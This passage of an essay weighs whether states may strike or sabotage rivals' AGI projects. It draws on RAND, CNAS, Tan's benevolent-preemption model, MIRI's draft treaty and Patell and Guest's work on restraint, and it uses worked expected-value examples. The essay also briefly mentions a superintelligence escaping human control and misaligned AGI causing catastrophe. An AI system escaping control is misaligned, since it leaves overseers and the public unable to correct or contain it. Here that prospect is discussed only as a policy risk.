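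At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes went further than listing options, but did not call for using them. Deciding in advance what evidence would be good enough may even prevent a mistake, because officials in a crisis will be tempted to lower the standard. It would be safer if the agencies also asked what evidence would show that an attack was unjustified, and they should be open to concluding that they should never intervene.

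The options also deal with different dangers. Theft is much milder than bombing, since nobody dies and the owner keeps a working system. It could stop China from dominating a United States that had no AGI. But theft does not reduce the risk that China loses control of its AI, and it gives a second state an AI that it did not design and may not know how to manage. Bombing would reduce both dangers while the project was out of action, but it would also kill people who worked there and cut off businesses and hospitals that used the same computers.

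*Military strikes on China's data centers?* is an opinion piece in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, not a government statement. It likens talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, and warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The comparison with terrorism is a stretch, because terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten others, whereas this attack would aim to disable equipment. The warning is more persuasive. It resembles Luban's argument about preventive war, because nearly every large country is building something that another could call a strategic threat.

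TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reason. A and B faced this problem with each other's weapons. If falling behind gives a state the right to attack, China currently has the better claim, because American companies are ahead.

CNAS's own analysis weakens the case for force. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that China is about to develop AGI, a 30% chance that AGI would then let it dominate other states, and a 30% chance that it would use that dominance to conquer or subjugate them. The chance of conquest or subjugation is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5%. A government considering an attack has to multiply its own estimates in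 the same way, but if it is alarmed about the first step, it can easily forget the other two.

A strike that left the United States as the only state with advanced AI would also fail the order-building condition, because the rule it enforced would bind only China.

### Wars to keep a lead

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their analysis is political rather than technical. They develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of such a war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms, but that a state seems more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

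One possible explanation is that a state that already has AGI may expect to win easily. A state that fears a rival's project would have to attack a strong opponent on uncertain evidence. If that opponent has nuclear weapons, the state may prefer to accept the risk from the AI.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more likely war is also the harder one to justify. If A built a large dam of its own and then broke B's on the grounds that dams are dangerous, the other households would conclude that A wanted to have the only reservoir. A monopolist could answer that its own AI is safe and the rival's is not, much as Nozick's agency forbids only procedures that it considers unreliable. That could be true, but each side is likely to believe that its own AI is the safe one.

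### When each side thinks it is the safer one

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models what happens when states apply similar reasoning to deploying AGI first, rather than to attacking a rival. Tan calls it "benevolent preemption" when a state hurries to deploy its own AGI because it thinks a rival's would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose two states are racing and the winner takes everything. The prize is worth V, deploying costs I, the AGI is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each state D. The state that deploys first, the leader, can expect

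πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other, the follower, can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state is better off leading whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 1,000 and V = 100, the leader can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, and the follower can expect −500. Leading is better than following, although both are much worse than if nobody deployed. Deployment is worth more than nothing only if the prize is above 1,020, but a state in this race will deploy for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and shows that it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

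Now suppose each state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Following looks worse than before, because the state expects to lose 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 if its rival deploys. Its reason to lead grows by

D × (π_self − π_rival) = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100,

which Tan calls the saviour premium.

| What the state believes | Expected result if it leads | Expected result if it follows | Advantage of leading |
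| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both AGIs are equally safe | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| Its own AGI is safer | −460 | −600 | 140 |
| Its own AGI is safer, and there is no prize | −510 | −600 | 90 |

In the last row, the state would deploy first even though it had nothing to gain. It could honestly say that it did not want power and was acting only to protect humanity. The premium also grows with D, so the states that most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to deploy early, which makes one more likely. If two states each think they are safer than the other by ten percentage points, at least one of them is wrong. Both may also misjudge how much risk their haste adds, because in Tan's model the AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it.

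The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan describes a race that is already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default and nobody can deter it. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. In the example above, two states that could trust each other to wait would both get 0, which is better than −460. Tan's model therefore gives no reason to think waiting is irrational if the rival will wait too, but it does explain why a state that doubts its rival might not risk waiting.

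The two states could share the prize. If the follower received 40%, the prize would have to exceed 100, rather than 20, for leading to be better than following. If they shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. Tan also suggests making a state that deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, although nobody could collect compensation after an extinction.

The saviour premium also helps in judging an attack. Suppose a state destroys its rival's project and then deploys its own AGI. With the figures above, it has reduced the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 50%, so it may count only 100 units of averted harm in its favour. It could count the full 600 only if it also refrained from deploying and made sure that nobody else did. A state that cites the whole danger of a rival's AI to justify a war, while it keeps building its own, is claiming credit for a larger reduction in risk than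 it intends to deliver.

### A treaty and the states outside it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would stop the attackers' own projects too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for the halt, and report that many experts put the risk at around that level.

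The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Members could put pressure on others with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. Article XII of the draft would allow "Protective Actions" to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

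A state that freely joins a coalition and then breaks its rules has little ground for complaint if the other members enforce them. On Simmons's view of consent, joining freely could give the coalition rightful authority over the state, though he would ask whether its citizens had consented as well. Enforcement would still have to be necessary and proportionate. But the state would owe the other members an explanation for breaking the rules, and it could not dismiss their demand that it stop as coming from outsiders.

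This reasoning does not extend to a state that never signed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty does not bind a state without that state's consent. The UN Charter also overrides other agreements, so the members could not make an attack on an outsider legal by agreeing among themselves. If households A, B, C and D agree to ban dams and E does not, the four may be more likely than one to judge the danger correctly, but outnumbering E does not give them a right to its obedience.

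To attack an outsider, the coalition would therefore need another justification, such as defending the people the project endangers. Breaking the treaty's limits would not be enough evidence of danger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and it did not destroy anything. Scher and colleagues have a good reason to set the limit low, since nobody knows how much training a dangerous AI needs and algorithms keep improving. Members can accept this margin of safety for themselves. But an outsider that slightly exceeds the limit has broken a rule it never accepted and may have endangered nobody, so it is doubtful that it has lost its right not to be attacked.

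Scher and colleagues reply in effect that a halt with exceptions would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without stopping anyone else, another actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a serious argument for including every state. They expect most states to join once they understand the risks, and would offer hesitant states security and access to AI for permitted uses. These offers are much milder than force, and a coalition that included both superpowers could probably achieve a great deal with them.

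But consent given under pressure is worth less. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, but has no such rule for economic sanctions. A poor country that signs to escape sanctions may be legally bound even though it had little choice, which falls short of the free consent that Simmons requires.

Even so, the treaty comes closer than the other proposals to the order-building condition. The members would publish the limits in advance and submit their own projects to them, so a state that attacked a forbidden laboratory could not then build the same thing at home. The treaty's weakest point is that the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it, though other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects geopolitical realities and keeps the agreement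 flexible. To a small state, it would look like A and B writing the valley's charter together.

The risk of a mistaken attack also depends on whether every council member must approve it. If two governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing that a laboratory is dangerous, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If any member could act alone, adding members would make a mistaken attack more likely, as in the example of the ten states.

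The Security Council is a better route to authority over outsiders. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and has agreed to carry out the Council's binding decisions. If the United States and China sponsored a ban, they would need seven more of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

A state outside the treaty could then still object that the ban was unwise, but not that nobody had the right to impose it.

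The coalition's power would also be hard to end. It would last until researchers had worked out how to make superintelligence safe, and the coalition's leading members would help decide when that had happened. The military rulers of the Sahel have a similarly open-ended task. It would help if the ban lapsed on a fixed date unless the members renewed it, and if an independent panel judged the research.

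### Promising not to use the advantage

A state that stops its rivals, or gets far ahead of them, leaves them at its mercy. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries before they attack out of fear, by credibly committing not to "trample" them. They define trampling as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

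They find that AI worsens the usual commitment problem in two ways. The first is the power shift problem. A government that breaks a public promise today loses some of its reputation and perhaps some trade, but these losses may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger than all others. In the formula c > g + f, g becomes enormous while c may shrink. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, then break it.

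The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change, so a rival that completely trusts the current president could still have reason to worry. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more as they become able to get more. If each new administration has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's promise, the chance that five in a row keep it is about 59%.

Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that do more than show good intentions. Measures such as diplomacy, internal rules on who may use the most powerful systems, and changes to how the government decides to go to war would need no technical breakthrough. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave. This would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that the AI followed the specification and that nobody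 had a copy of the AI without the restriction.

A "foreclosure guarantee" would go further by making it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample others, whatever a later government wanted. The relinquishment condition calls for this kind of commitment because it does not depend on the powerful party's goodwill. It is also the hardest kind to provide. Patell and Guest class escrow mechanisms and automatic degradation as speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist. In an escrow, a third party usually holds something valuable until both sides have met their obligations, but the owner of an AI system might be able to keep a copy.

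Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would gain it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. The overall chance of China being trampled this way is 10%. If restraint measures reduced the 40% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. A government that would go to war at 8% but not at 5% would then hold back, even though it still did not trust the United States very much.

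These measures are meant for a state that has not attacked anyone. A state that had just bombed its rival's laboratories would find it much harder to convince that rival of its restraint. The attacker could best support its promise of restraint by giving something up at the same time, for instance by closing its own equivalent project under inspection.

### Is there still time to negotiate?

An attack meets the least-coercive-means condition only if milder measures would not work well enough, and several remain largely untried. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of winning a race could provoke one. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley. If they are right, an attack might give China a reason to race that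 it now lacks, as the bombing of Osirak gave Iraq a reason to start a secret weapons programme.

States can also protect themselves without stopping anyone else's AI project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Like moving the houses below the dam to higher ground, this approach coerces nobody. It would be useful against many kinds of attack, but it might not help against a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control.

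Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, which is too new to have shown whether either side will accept limits or inspections. But a government can hardly call an attack its last resort while it is still arranging meetings with the target. The United States faced the same problem when it bombed Iran.

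One side might use the talks to gain time. Whether they are worth this risk depends on how close the rival is to building a superintelligence and what an attack would achieve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival finishes one during a year of talks, and a 10% chance that this would end in catastrophe. The talks then add a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If attacking now carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, and the two disasters were equally bad, it would be better to talk even if the talks were certain to fail.

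Someone who thinks extinction would be five times as bad as a nuclear war would count the risk of talking as 2.5%, which makes the attack look slightly better. But this assumes that the attack would remove the whole danger. If it only halved the danger, because the rival had a second site or could rebuild underground, the added risk of talking would count as only 1.25%, and talking would be better again. The attacker would also have to count the people the attack was certain to kill, in addition to the risk of nuclear war.

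The case for attacking would be stronger if the rival were much closer to finishing. On the same figures, if an attack only halved the danger, the rival's chance of finishing within the year would have to exceed 8% before attacking was better, even for someone who gave extinction five times the weight. Governments could estimate that chance better by exchanging information about large training runs and allowing inspectors into the biggest data centres. China and the United States could start doing this before agreeing on any limit. If one of them refused every form of inspection, the other would have better evidence of danger than it has now.
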